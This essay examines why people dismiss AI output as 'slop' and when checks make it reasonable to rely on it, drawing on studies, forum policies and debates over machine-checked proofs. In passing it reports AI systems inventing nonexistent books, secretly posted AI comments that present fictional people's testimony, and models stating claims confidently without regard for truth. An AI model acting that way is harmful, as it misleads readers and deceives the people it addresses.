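# Why AI output is dismissed as slop, and when checking makes it reasonable to rely on it

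## What people mean by slop, and what checking a claim involves

"Slop" is the everyday word for poor material made by generative AI, systems that produce text, images, software and mathematical proofs on request. Many of these systems are built around large language models (LLMs), programs that learn the patterns of language from enormous amounts of text. People often apply a source discount to AI output, which means they think less of an essay, a proof or a scientific finding once they learn that an AI produced it.

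Trusting output less because an AI produced it is reasonable if most AI output of that kind turns out to be bad, but it is a serious mistake if the output is sound and someone could easily have confirmed that. The two situations are hard to tell apart when people use "slop" for several different complaints.

### How the word got its meaning

The word "slop" is much older than AI. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) says it meant "soft mud" in the 1700s, food waste for pigs in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, found it used as an insult on the anonymous forum 4chan from February 2010, for films and other culture that users thought lazy and interchangeable. The AI sense appeared in 2024. O'Toole (2024), in *Word: Slop*, a note to a mailing list for students of American English, cited a Rolling Stone article from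 that January and a post of 6 May by an X user called deepfates, who compared "slop" to "spam".

Two days after that post, the software developer Simon Willison took up the comparison in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024). Willison, an LLM enthusiast, wrote that plenty of AI content is not slop, just as plenty of advertising is not spam. He objected to content that somebody generates mindlessly and pushes on people who never asked for it. His later shorthand for slop, in *40 posts tagged "slop"*, is "unrequested and unreviewed".

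Willison had two uses in mind for the word, and they are in tension. In *19th May 2024*, he hoped it would shame publishers by making clear that publishing unreviewed AI content is bad behaviour. A month later, in The New York Times' *First came spam, now with AI we've got slop* (2024), he recommended it to readers: "Ignore that article; it's slop". But readers can see or guess whether an AI wrote an article more easily than they can tell whether anyone reviewed it, which they usually can't.

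Dictionaries mostly define slop from the reader's point of view, and none of the four definitions here mentions review. Oxford's 2024 shortlist entry also covers conduct, specifically sharing that is "indiscriminate or intrusive". Macquarie Dictionary's *Word of the Year 2025 Shortlist* (2025) includes the condition that the user did not request the content, alongside low quality and frequent errors. Merriam-Webster's definition requires only low quality and production by AI, usually in quantity. Cambridge's entry of June 2025 covers very low-quality internet content, "especially" the kind AI creates, so a person can produce slop without AI.

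By January 2026, when the American Dialect Society voted "slop" its 2025 word of the year, people often said "slop" to mean AI slop, according to *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026). People have also formed new words from it. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words 27 July 2026* (2026) lists "tasteslop", for AI images of clothes or interiors that are meant to be stylish but look bland.

Other definitions come from people who have to deal with slop. A Bluesky user called Neurotica, whom Willison quoted in March 2026, defined it as anything that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. This definition depends only on how effort is split between producer and consumer, regardless of quality or whether AI was used. Another defines slop as language model output of little value.

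### From where it came from to what it is worth

The two-part definition is probably closest to how people talk. The first part is a fact about origin, which a byline or a telltale phrase may settle in seconds. The second is a judgement of worth, which normally takes some reading. Someone who has established only the origin can call a piece "slop" without realising that they are also judging its worth.

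Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates this kind of step in *Sneaking in Connotations* with a story about Danny, whose dictionary defines the invented word "wiggin" as a person with green eyes and black hair. Danny sees such a man enter a restaurant and remarks that wiggins commit all sorts of crimes. His sister objects that he has not seen this one commit any. Danny replies that the man has green eyes and black hair, so by the dictionary's definition he is a wiggin. But the definition doesn't include crime, which Danny added himself.

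The step is harder to catch with "slop" because low value is part of the definition. A person who calls an unread text slop is adding nothing to the dictionary's meaning, but they haven't checked whether the text is of low value, which is one of the definition's two conditions. Yudkowsky's remedy still works, which is to drop the word and ask whether the text is any good.

Philosophers use the term "thick concepts" for words that both describe and evaluate, such as "courageous" and "rude". They disagree about whether the evaluation can follow from the description alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Philippa Foot thought it could, because anyone who grants that a remark gives offence by showing a lack of respect must also grant that it is rude. R. M. Hare replied that, by the same reasoning, anyone who grants that a man comes from Germany would have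 to share the contempt in an ethnic slur for Germans, which is absurd, since the speaker can just say "German". Hare's reply does not settle the matter, because declining to use a word does not show that the word doesn't apply.

Description and judgment are easier to separate in "slop" than in "rude", because there is already a neutral phrase, "AI-generated". Calling something worthless because it is AI-generated assumes something about what AI-generated things are usually like. That assumption may be true, but it is a claim about frequencies, so it needs figures to support it, and it can hold for one kind of output and fail for another.

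Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", written between January 2023 and October 2025. In 35 of them, they found a complaint about AI origin itself, apart from any visible flaw. One user, for example, liked the message of an AI image but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Complaints about visible faults, such as fused limbs and misspelt signs, were three times as common, at 108. But the forums dealt mainly with pictures and video, where such faults are easy to spot. Flaws in a proof or a statistical analysis are harder to see, so people are probably more tempted to judge that kind of work by its origin.

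Some people defend the jump from "made by AI" to "slop". The web developer Baldur Bjarnason argues that "slop" is an evasion, because the public already calls unwanted AI-generated content "AI". The marketing writer Seth Godin (2026) disagrees in *AI slop*, where he uses "slop" for a novel he had just given up on, whose author boasted of using no AI.

### Three questions in one word

Someone who calls a piece of work slop may mean that it is wrong, that it isn't worth reading, or that no one takes responsibility for it.

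In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with books that do not exist. No one had taken responsibility for the list. The newspaper's owner had licensed the section containing it from King Features, and told the news site 404 Media that none of its own staff had reviewed it.

The answers often differ. Armin Ronacher, who maintains open-source software, complains of bug reports in which a user saw a real fault and then had an AI write it up. The user's observation is buried under guesses about causes and suggested fixes to the wrong code. He would rather have just the command, what the user expected, what happened, and the exact error. By contrast, a computer-checked proof can be correct in every step but nearly unreadable.

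Sometimes people's complaint about slop is entirely about responsibility. For four months up to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum to see whether they changed people's minds. Willison called this "grade A slop", though he noted that the researchers had reviewed the comments before posting them, which means they weren't slop by his own definition. He was upset because the comments recounted the lives of people who never existed, so no real person was giving the testimony. Godin's preferred question, "Who approved this?", is also about responsibility.

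Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people, including writers, linguists and philosophers, what makes a text slop. They grouped the answers into three themes: how useful the information is, how accurate and fair it is, and how well the text reads. Three professional copy-editors then judged news articles, some written by humans and some by AI, and short AI answers to search queries. All three read 55 of the items, and they agreed on which of these were slop about as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is much rarer than the other, but a measure that corrects for this was no higher than 0.21.

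The same editors agreed much more about where the faults were. In the news articles, between 64% and 80% of the passages they marked overlapped with a colleague's. The faults associated with a verdict of slop also varied with the text's purpose. In the search answers they were factual errors and bad structure, while in the news articles they were mainly padding, irrelevance and tone. The panel had only three editors, but their results suggest that readers who argue over whether something is slop would make more progress by discussing specific faults in specific sentences.

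### Evidence from the source and evidence from the output

Of the three questions, correctness is the one that evidence can most nearly settle, and the evidence comes in two kinds.

Source evidence is what a reader can infer about a thing from knowing who or what made it. It consists mainly of the base rate, the share of items of a given kind that turn out to be good. If nineteen in twenty of the bug reports a project receives from AI tools are false alarms, an unexamined one probably is too.

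Output evidence comes from examining the work itself. A check here is a procedure for accepting or rejecting work regardless of who produced it, such as running a program or redoing a calculation. An editor in Chicago could have used a library catalogue to reject the reading list in a few minutes without knowing that an AI was involved.

A recognisable AI style is mostly source evidence, even though it appears in the output. A reader who notices it infers that a model probably wrote the text, then judges the text by how often such writing is bad. *On Slop*, an essay by a blogger who drafts with Anthropic's Claude, distinguishes this style from bad thinking, which is far older than language models, but grants that readers are rational to skip prose written in it because the two tend to occur together. The style can also be removed. The blogger built a program that rewrites paragraphs until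 the telltale features are gone, and in a blind comparison of 40 paragraphs he preferred the rewritten version to the human original about half the time. The comparison reflects only his taste, and he recognised some of the originals.

Nor does a procedure become good evidence just by being applied to the output. In another of his comparisons, the blogger preferred human-written text 90% of the time, while the AI model he had set up as a judge picked it 5% of the time. Shaib and colleagues had three AI models of 2025 label texts as slop, and the models flagged between 3% and 8% of them, against about a third for the copy-editors. (The editors barely agreed among themselves, so the models had no firm standard to match.)

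Mathematics has the strictest checks. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program in which people or AI systems write a proof in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. It applies the same rules to every proof, including the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified that proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

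### Putting the two together

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine what a reader believed beforehand with a new piece of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 19 mean one true claim for every nineteen false ones, which is a probability of 5%. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

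Suppose that only one in twenty of an AI system's claims of a certain kind is true, so the prior odds that such a claim is true are 1 to 19. An expert reads one of these claims quickly and finds no error, which is ten times as likely to happen if the claim is true as if it is false. The posterior odds are then 10 to 19, a probability of 10/29, or about 34%.

The figure stays so low because most such claims are false. Out of 2,000, 100 are true and 1,900 are false. If the expert passes 90% of the true claims and 9% of the false ones, 90 true claims and 171 false ones pass. A decent reading therefore raises the probability that a claim is true nearly sevenfold, from 5% to about 34%, but a claim that passes is still more likely to be false than true.

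Suppose the same expert checks claims from a source that is right half the time. The prior odds are 1 to 1, so a claim that passes the check has posterior odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. The expert read just as carefully and reached the same result, so the difference between 34% and 91% comes entirely from the source. A check with a much higher likelihood ratio would narrow that gap, because the starting odds would matter less.

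Both numbers are hard to get in practice. People tend to guess at the base rate, and a likelihood ratio measured on human work may not apply to AI work if the two contain different kinds of errors. The calculation also covers only whether a claim is true. A true claim can still waste a reader's time, and even a high probability doesn't make anyone accountable if the claim is wrong.

People can accept all of this arithmetic and still disagree about what to do with a piece of AI work. Some think it is sensible to discount the work because AI made it, especially when reading it takes more effort than generating it did. Others hold that even passing a check is not enough, because people want more from a piece of work than correctness.

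## The case for discounting AI output before reading it

People who skip AI output on sight are usually following a rule about how to spend their time. They receive more than they could ever read, so they have to choose what to open before they know what is in it. The source helps them choose because a reader may need only a second to see that a model wrote a paper, but an hour to find out whether the paper is any good. If most such papers are bad, the reader can make better use of that hour by reading something else.

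Defenders of the rule add that fluent writing no longer shows that anyone made an effort, that a bad text now makes far more work for its readers than it did for the sender, and that often nobody will take responsibility for its claims.

### What a reader can afford to open

Suppose that 5% of the AI-written submissions someone receives are good. A good one is worth ten hours, because it saves the reader ten hours of work, and reading any of them takes one hour. The expected gain from opening one is:

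0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 hours

Suppose each AI output takes an hour to read, 5% are good, and each good one saves the reader 10 hours. Reading a hundred would take 100 hours and save 50. Reading would break even if 10% were good, or if each good one saved 20 hours.

Now suppose the reader has a reliable check that takes three minutes, or 0.05 of an hour. They run it on everything and read only what passes, so each good submission brings in ten hours and costs one to read:

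0.05 × 9 − 0.05 = +0.4 hours

The hundred submissions now take five hours to check and five to read, and the reader still gets 50 hours back, even though the submissions are no better than before. The check would be worthwhile if it took up to 27 minutes per submission, and a three-minute check would be worthwhile even if only one submission in 150 were good.

Real checks are imperfect, but a fairly good one is enough here. The expert in the earlier example passed 90% of true claims and 9% of false ones. If that quick reading took three minutes and the same rates held for good and bad submissions, the gain would be about 0.27 hours after subtracting the time wasted on bad submissions that passed.

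A low base rate of good output justifies leaving AI writing unread when there is no easy way to test it, as is usually the case with essays, reports and opinions. The argument is much weaker for a program that comes with tests or a number that anyone can recompute.

A reader with a full inbox also has to choose between AI output and work from colleagues. If 30% of the colleagues' work is good, reading it unchecked for ten hours yields a net gain of 20 hours, while spending ten hours checking and reading AI output yields 40. But if the three-minute check also works on the colleagues' work, ten hours of checking and reading that yields about 76. A quick check can therefore make AI output worth reading and still leave colleagues' work as the better use of the reader's time.

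The 5% is made up, and the whole argument depends on it. People who defend the discount mostly base their figure on the AI output they receive, as the maintainers of the data-transfer program curl did with AI-written bug reports.

### When fluent prose stopped being a signal

Readers used to be able to infer from a long, fluent and relevant text that somebody had spent time on it, even before they judged its content. Economists call this a signal, following Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. A signal is informative when it is easier for good candidates to send than for bad ones, so that mostly the good ones bother. A cover letter that engages with the details of a job is one example, but once a program can write that letter for anybody in seconds, bad candidates send it too.

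In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert measured this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored the proposals out of 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the particular job. Proposals that nearly copied the same freelancer's other proposals got no marks for tailoring.

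Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) helped a freelancer as much as cutting their price by about $26, a large amount when bids ran from $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase was worth about $15.

Employers had reason to care less about the quality of proposals. In the earlier period, hired freelancers with better proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, a proposal's score didn't detectably predict that result, though the comparison rests on only 1,659 jobs. Scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer reflected effort. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Time spent on a proposal still predicted a good result, but employers can't see how long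 someone spent.

(The signal was never very costly. Before ChatGPT, freelancers took about a minute and a half on average to read the post and write the proposal.)

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million bids on the same site in the months around April 2023, when the AI tool appeared. They measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between letter and job post. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and fell further among employers who had hired recently. It also weakened for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters those were, so people who still wrote their own lost much of the credit for tailoring them.

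It is less clear how much harm this does. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in it hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, though nobody has observed the 19% drop in a real market. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion after the tool's launch. Both results could be right, since five months is not long and steady totals can hide a change in who gets the work.

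Something similar has happened to scientific prose. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They used the wording of abstracts to estimate which papers had LLM help, and the length of sentences and words to score how complex the writing was. They then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

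More complex writing went with a better chance of publication for papers written without LLM help, but a worse chance for papers written with it. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. Authors who took up LLMs also posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't, depending on the archive. So an editor who had learned to take polished, dense prose as a good sign had more papers to judge, and for many of them such prose was now a bad sign.

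The study doesn't show that using an LLM makes a paper worse. Authors chose whether to use one, and the detection method almost certainly misses text that they edited heavily, so careless papers are probably overrepresented among those it flags. The data also stop in June 2024, several generations of models ago.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends continued after 2022 much as before. The share of scientific terms in papers' vocabulary kept rising, from which they conclude that LLMs have not diluted papers with slop. That conclusion seems too strong, because they measured vocabulary, section headings and reference counts, and a model can add plenty of technical terms to a paper that has no substance. Their results are still evidence against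 the idea that scientific writing has visibly collapsed.

If fluency no longer indicates quality, a reader should stop giving credit for it and expect a fluent page to be as good as the average submission of its kind. That is a lower expectation than the same page would have earned in 2021, but losing the signal is no reason to assume the page is worse than average, as people sometimes do.

### The bill goes to the reader

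In 2013 the software developer Alberto Brandolini remarked on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it. In *AI and Brandolini's Hell Loop* (2026), Calçado describes how AI has changed that ratio at work. Colleagues who had done no research used to bring him strong opinions about his technical designs, and he would ask exactly what they would do instead and how it would fit the schedule. Most dropped the matter, but a few learned about the problem and came back with something useful.

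Now the colleague uploads some documents to a chatbot and asks it to make the case. The result is long and has all the right keywords, and Calçado has to read all of it to find the factual errors and the holes in the argument. If he lists them, the colleague can paste the list back into the chatbot and ask for a defence. Each round takes Calçado an afternoon and the colleague a minute. His request for work no longer filters people, because the work no longer takes much effort. So he stops engaging with arguments of this kind.

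That seems right when the sender won't do any thinking, because no amount of diligence by the reader can win such an exchange. But the problem goes away if the colleague has read the document and can defend it. The argument also concerns only text that one person pushes on another. Someone who asks a model a question and reads the answer does the work on both sides and can stop at any time.

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes a rule that a human must improve AI text before posting it, unless the point is to show what a model wrote. Gwern argues that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it, and that any reader who wants a chatbot's unedited opinion can ask for it.

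The sociologist Alex Hanna, in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *I Hate Wasting Time on Identifying AI Slop*, sees no reason to read what nobody could be bothered to write. She also resents the effort of working out whether something is AI-made, which means studying adverts for strange artefacts and reading through bland text to guess whether anyone cared about it.

Her complaint is fair, and it also poses a problem for discounting AI output before reading it. A reader can easily learn the source when there is a label or an honest sender. Inferring it from clues can take as much effort as looking at the content, and the clues become outdated. Bekkerman and colleagues found that use of "delve", once a well-known sign of ChatGPT's prose, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025.

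### Nobody to ask

People take much of what they know on someone else's word, which is sensible because a person who asserts something in public risks their reputation. The blogger TsviBT makes the fullest version of this accountability argument in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). Others can ask the person what they meant, how they know and what would change their mind. They can also trace a rumour back through three people to its source, and remember who was wrong. TsviBT argues that text pasted from a model offers none of this, and that this would hold even if language models had minds, because the text still wouldn't be the testimony of the person who posted it.

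TsviBT also argues that someone who hasn't investigated the surprising claims in such text doesn't know enough to post it, and that someone who has could write something better themselves. If the text contains nothing surprising, TsviBT sees little point in posting it.

The middle part of the argument is weak, because plenty of people can check their work thoroughly and still write it up badly, especially in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output, 43% to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably, they think, because writing in English had become easier. A chemist in Osaka who has run the experiment and read every line of the model's English can answer questions about all of it, so the accountability argument doesn't apply to her paper.

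Where no such person exists, the argument is strongest for claims that readers can't verify, such as what somebody saw, felt or concluded after years in a trade. It is much weaker for a calculation, which a reader can check without knowing anybody's character.

#### Indifference to truth

A related charge is that language models produce text without regard to whether it is right, rather than simply making mistakes. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who says whatever suits the purpose without caring whether it is true. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that the second description fits chatbots because designers built them to produce text that looks human. The paper calls their output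 at least "soft" bullshit, meaning text produced with no concern for truth, whether or not there is an intention to mislead.

In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024), Sarah Fisher, another philosopher, agreed that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argued that models with suitable safeguards needn't do so, which means it depends on how the particular system works. Her objection is stronger now that developers train models on mathematics and code by rewarding answers that pass a check. This training pushes models toward true answers, whether or not it amounts to caring about truth.

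A simpler problem with the charge is that a source's attitude toward truth is only a rough guide to how often the source is right, which is what a reader needs to know. People rely on thermometers, which have no concern for truth, because their readings follow the temperature. A commenter on TsviBT's essay made a similar point about live-action role-play, a game in which people act as invented characters. The characters have no reputations or real beliefs, but in one game the commenter joined, several of them worked together on a logic puzzle and found a real solution.

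The charge is still partly right, though. People who don't know a subject often say so. TsviBT found models much less likely to, at least in reproductive biology, where they gave summaries that were false, out of date or too vague to be useful. This is one person's experience with 2025 models. If it holds more widely, models sound about equally confident whether or not they have good grounds, and readers lose the signs of doubt they use to decide which sentences to check.

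### Three sets of rules

Institutions that receive a lot of text have had to turn these arguments into rules, and they have picked different things to punish.

The first rule on LLM writing at LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, was mostly about checking. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* told authors to spend at least one minute per 50 words (40 minutes for a 2,000-word post) and to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. It also told them to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that this style rule had in practice banned LLM text, and that they had enforced the ban fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on everyone else.

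They replaced it in 2026 with a rule based on whether a person or a model wrote the text. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires any text that a model wrote or substantially revised to go in a labelled block, even if a human edited it afterwards. Code is exempt, as are facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help but wrote up personally. Software rejects posts if the text outside the blocks scores too high on an AI detector. The moderators, who took their reasoning largely from TsviBT, want "I was surprised by this" to mean that a person was surprised.

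arXiv, the site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, went the other way in May 2026. FlowingData (2026) reproduced the statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a model produced, they get a one-year ban, and after that arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Invented references count as evidence, and so do stray remarks from the chatbot. CERN Courier (2026) gives the example of a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Researchers may still use models to draft, edit and analyse, as The Next Web points out.

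So arXiv punishes a failure to check. Sharp (*In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills*, 2026) points out that this could catch people who have never used a chatbot, because authors often copy a reference from another paper without looking it up. She admits to having done it herself. In 2024 a Swedish team invented a disease called "bixonimania" and described it in two preprints, one of which stated that the entire paper was made up. Other researchers cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed article, which the journal later retracted. An author who copies a citation to a paper that doesn't exist now risks a ban, but Sharp does not think this makes the policy wrong.

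Dietterich's reason for the ban is that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is an exaggeration, since a paper with one fake reference may contain a correct theorem, but it is sensible to distrust the authors. Anyone who had read the reference list carefully would probably have caught the fake, so its presence suggests that they didn't read the rest carefully either. The rule will miss authors who clean up the references and check nothing else. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at arXiv's scale.

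STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets both authors and reviewers use AI. Its programme committee explained the experimental rules for the 2027 meeting in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). The committee worries that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. The submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

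These rules restore some of what was lost when text became easy to produce. Under the cap, each submission uses up one of the author's five chances. A public name puts the author's reputation at stake, and explaining a proof on camera is hard for someone who doesn't follow it, though an author could read from a script. The rules target authors who can't account for what they submit, rather than AI use or unchecked text as such. Submissions have still risen. The public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, against about 800 at each of the two previous meetings, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules.

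Of the three, only LessWrong's current rule depends on who wrote the words. That makes sense for a site where people go to find out what other people think, but it would be a poor rule for a repository of theorems.

### What a filter by source throws away

Any filter based on source rejects some good work. If 5% of submissions are good, a reader who skips a thousand of them misses 50 good ones. By the arithmetic above, that can still be the right decision for the reader. But the people who submitted those 50 lose a chance at an audience, and everyone who would have used the work goes without it.

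Newcomers are likely to lose the most. When cover letters stopped being informative, employers relied on work histories instead. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a freelancer's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22%, and they note that this may favour established workers. Kusumegi and colleagues expect the same in science, where editors would rely on famous names and institutions. That would undo some of the benefit of LLMs for researchers who struggle with English.

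In the comments under LessWrong's announcement, Neel Nanda, a well-known AI researcher, explained that he often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose and then edits the result. He feared he would have to label several of his most widely read posts, and that readers would take the label to mean slop they should ignore. Moderators looked at the posts and told him the posts were fine. One moderator offered to let authors ask for an exemption if they truly stood behind their AI-edited text, but said that people, including many with high standing on the site, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they did. An unknown author who works the same way can also ask, but has no popular posts to point to. The announcement warns new users that a post made up mostly of labelled AI text is unlikely to be approved.

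Someone who rejects all AI submissions unread also can't learn whether they have improved. If the share of good submissions rose from 5% to 20%, reading one would gain an hour on average instead of losing half an hour, but this person would still believe the old figure. Models are improving so fast that the figure could be out of date within months. Opening a few submissions at random now and then takes little time and would help keep it current.

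Defenders of the discount can accept all of this and reply that they are deciding where to direct their attention, without judging whether the work is true. A publisher who returns a manuscript unread hasn't called it bad. They are no more obliged to read everything they receive than they were when the senders were human. They can honestly say they haven't read something and don't intend to, and they don't have to find a mistake in it to defend that answer.

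The reply works only for people who stick to it. If a submission had a 5% chance of being good before someone skipped it, it still has a 5% chance afterwards, because skipping it produced no evidence. Someone who then tells others that it is wrong, or that the problem it claims to solve is still open, has turned a decision about how to spend their time into a factual claim. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy.

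People also overstep when they apply the rule where its reasons don't hold. A referee who has agreed to assess a paper has already committed the time, and can't treat a lack of time as a judgement on the paper's merits. A low success rate among AI-written essays is weak evidence about AI-written proofs. And relying on the base rate no longer saves a reader any time when a three-minute check is available, or when someone trustworthy has already run one and published the result.

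## The case that a passed check is not enough

A check can establish that a claim is true, but some mathematicians and computer scientists think this is only a small part of what people want from a piece of work. They usually make the argument about proofs. If a computer has confirmed every step of a proof that nobody has read, they ask what anyone has learned from it, and whether people who now believe the theorem are just trusting a machine.

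### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

The argument began as a dispute about software. In the 1970s many computer scientists hoped to guarantee that programs worked. They wanted to use formal logic to prove that each program met its specification, a precise description of what it should do. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) replied that mathematicians don't gain confidence in theorems this way, so programmers shouldn't expect to gain confidence in programs this way either.

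They described a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues at a blackboard and writes it up if they find it interesting and believable. Referees read it, then a wider audience. Readers who accept it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. An error could be found at any of these stages. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers leave when divided, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. On this account, mathematicians believe a theorem because it has held up through years of use.

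A proof on its own settles much less, as one of their examples shows. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's, though at least one proof had to be wrong. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider the problem.

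Formal verifications of programs can't go through this process. Even a small program's verification could run to dozens of pages and contain no idea a reader might want to borrow. Nobody would read it, so nobody would simplify it or notice its errors, and people could only believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith". De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no real-life program would ever pass an automatic verifier.

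That prediction was wrong. In *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, Recto (2020) cites CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, and seL4, the core of an operating system, both of which have machine-checked proofs. This progress came even though, according to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, funding for program verification fell after the earlier paper appeared and students were told to avoid the field.

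The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, thought the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions from them. That seems fair, because the paper describes well how mathematicians absorb a result but assumes that only readers can catch errors. A proof assistant could help to resolve a dispute like the topologists', because the group with the faulty proof would get stuck when it tried to formalise the bad step.

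### A single bit

After OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematics papers in October 2026, two of the three authors returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), which makes three objections to machine-checked proofs. The specification objection is that the formal statement may differ from what people meant, and the regress objection is that the checker is also software that somebody has to trust. Both depend on how Lean works. The utility objection would hold even if the statement were right and Lean had no bugs.

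DeMillo and Lipton argue that mathematicians get one bit of information from a checked proof nobody can read, namely whether it was verified. Mathematicians value proofs for techniques they can use on other problems. DeMillo and Lipton call a proof's usefulness "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. They compare knowing that a machine has solved a problem to knowing that a supercomputer can calculate π to a trillion digits.

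One bit may even be an overestimate. Someone who gives a statement probability p gains log₂(1/p) bits of information by learning that it is true. A mathematician who was already 95% sure of the Riemann hypothesis would gain only about 0.07 bits by learning that it is true, far less than from the result of a coin toss.

But a little information can be very useful. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is certain to be right if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Michael Rabin later produced a version that doesn't need the hypothesis but has a tiny chance of error, and De Millo and colleagues discussed it in 1979. The November 2026 proof covers the generalised form, so Miller's test is now certain to be right, and someone who wants to test a number needs only the verdict.

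DeMillo and Lipton partly answer this. They note that a theorem of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then this follows" stays valid whether or not the hypothesis turns out to be true, and that nobody goes through the literature deleting the "if". That is true of the theorem, but anyone relying on its conclusion has good reason to care whether the hypothesis is true.

The one-bit description also fits Lean's verdict better than it fits the proof, because the Lean files contain the whole argument, though in a form that is very hard to read. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how Alpöge released about 17.4 million lines of Lean for the Riemann proof on 20 November. A rewrite five days later included a compact edition about 150 times shorter, and people soon began writing guides. One guide runs to 265 pages and still takes thirteen steps of the central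 argument on trust. It is far from a readable proof, but it could not have been written from Lean's verdict alone.

Many AI proofs are also readable from the start. Juhász (2026), an Oxford mathematician, points out in *AI and Mathematics* that people can study and generalise the techniques in an AI proof they can read and check. The utility objection therefore applies to a proof only while it is unreadable.

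DeMillo and Lipton also revived the 1979 prediction, writing that formal provers will "always report *FAILED*" on truly interesting theorems. Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that same month.

### What theorems used to indicate

*On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the topologist William Thurston, is the best-known account of what a passed check leaves out. Thurston argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of how they do it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thought this had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true, and that people wanted to understand why it was true.

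Thurston's own career provides some evidence. As a young man he proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a conventional, forbidding style, and within a couple of years people were leaving the field. He thought good questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from, and mathematicians were advising each other to stay away from the field because he was "cleaning it out". He had assumed that people wanted answers, and found that they also wanted personal understanding and some theorems of their own to prove.

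When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining himself. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and many groups held seminars on the notes.

This is one person's recollection, and people may have left foliations for other reasons. But nobody disputes that the theorems were correct. If Thurston was right about the cause, a flood of correct but unreadable results can damage a field even when a human produces them.

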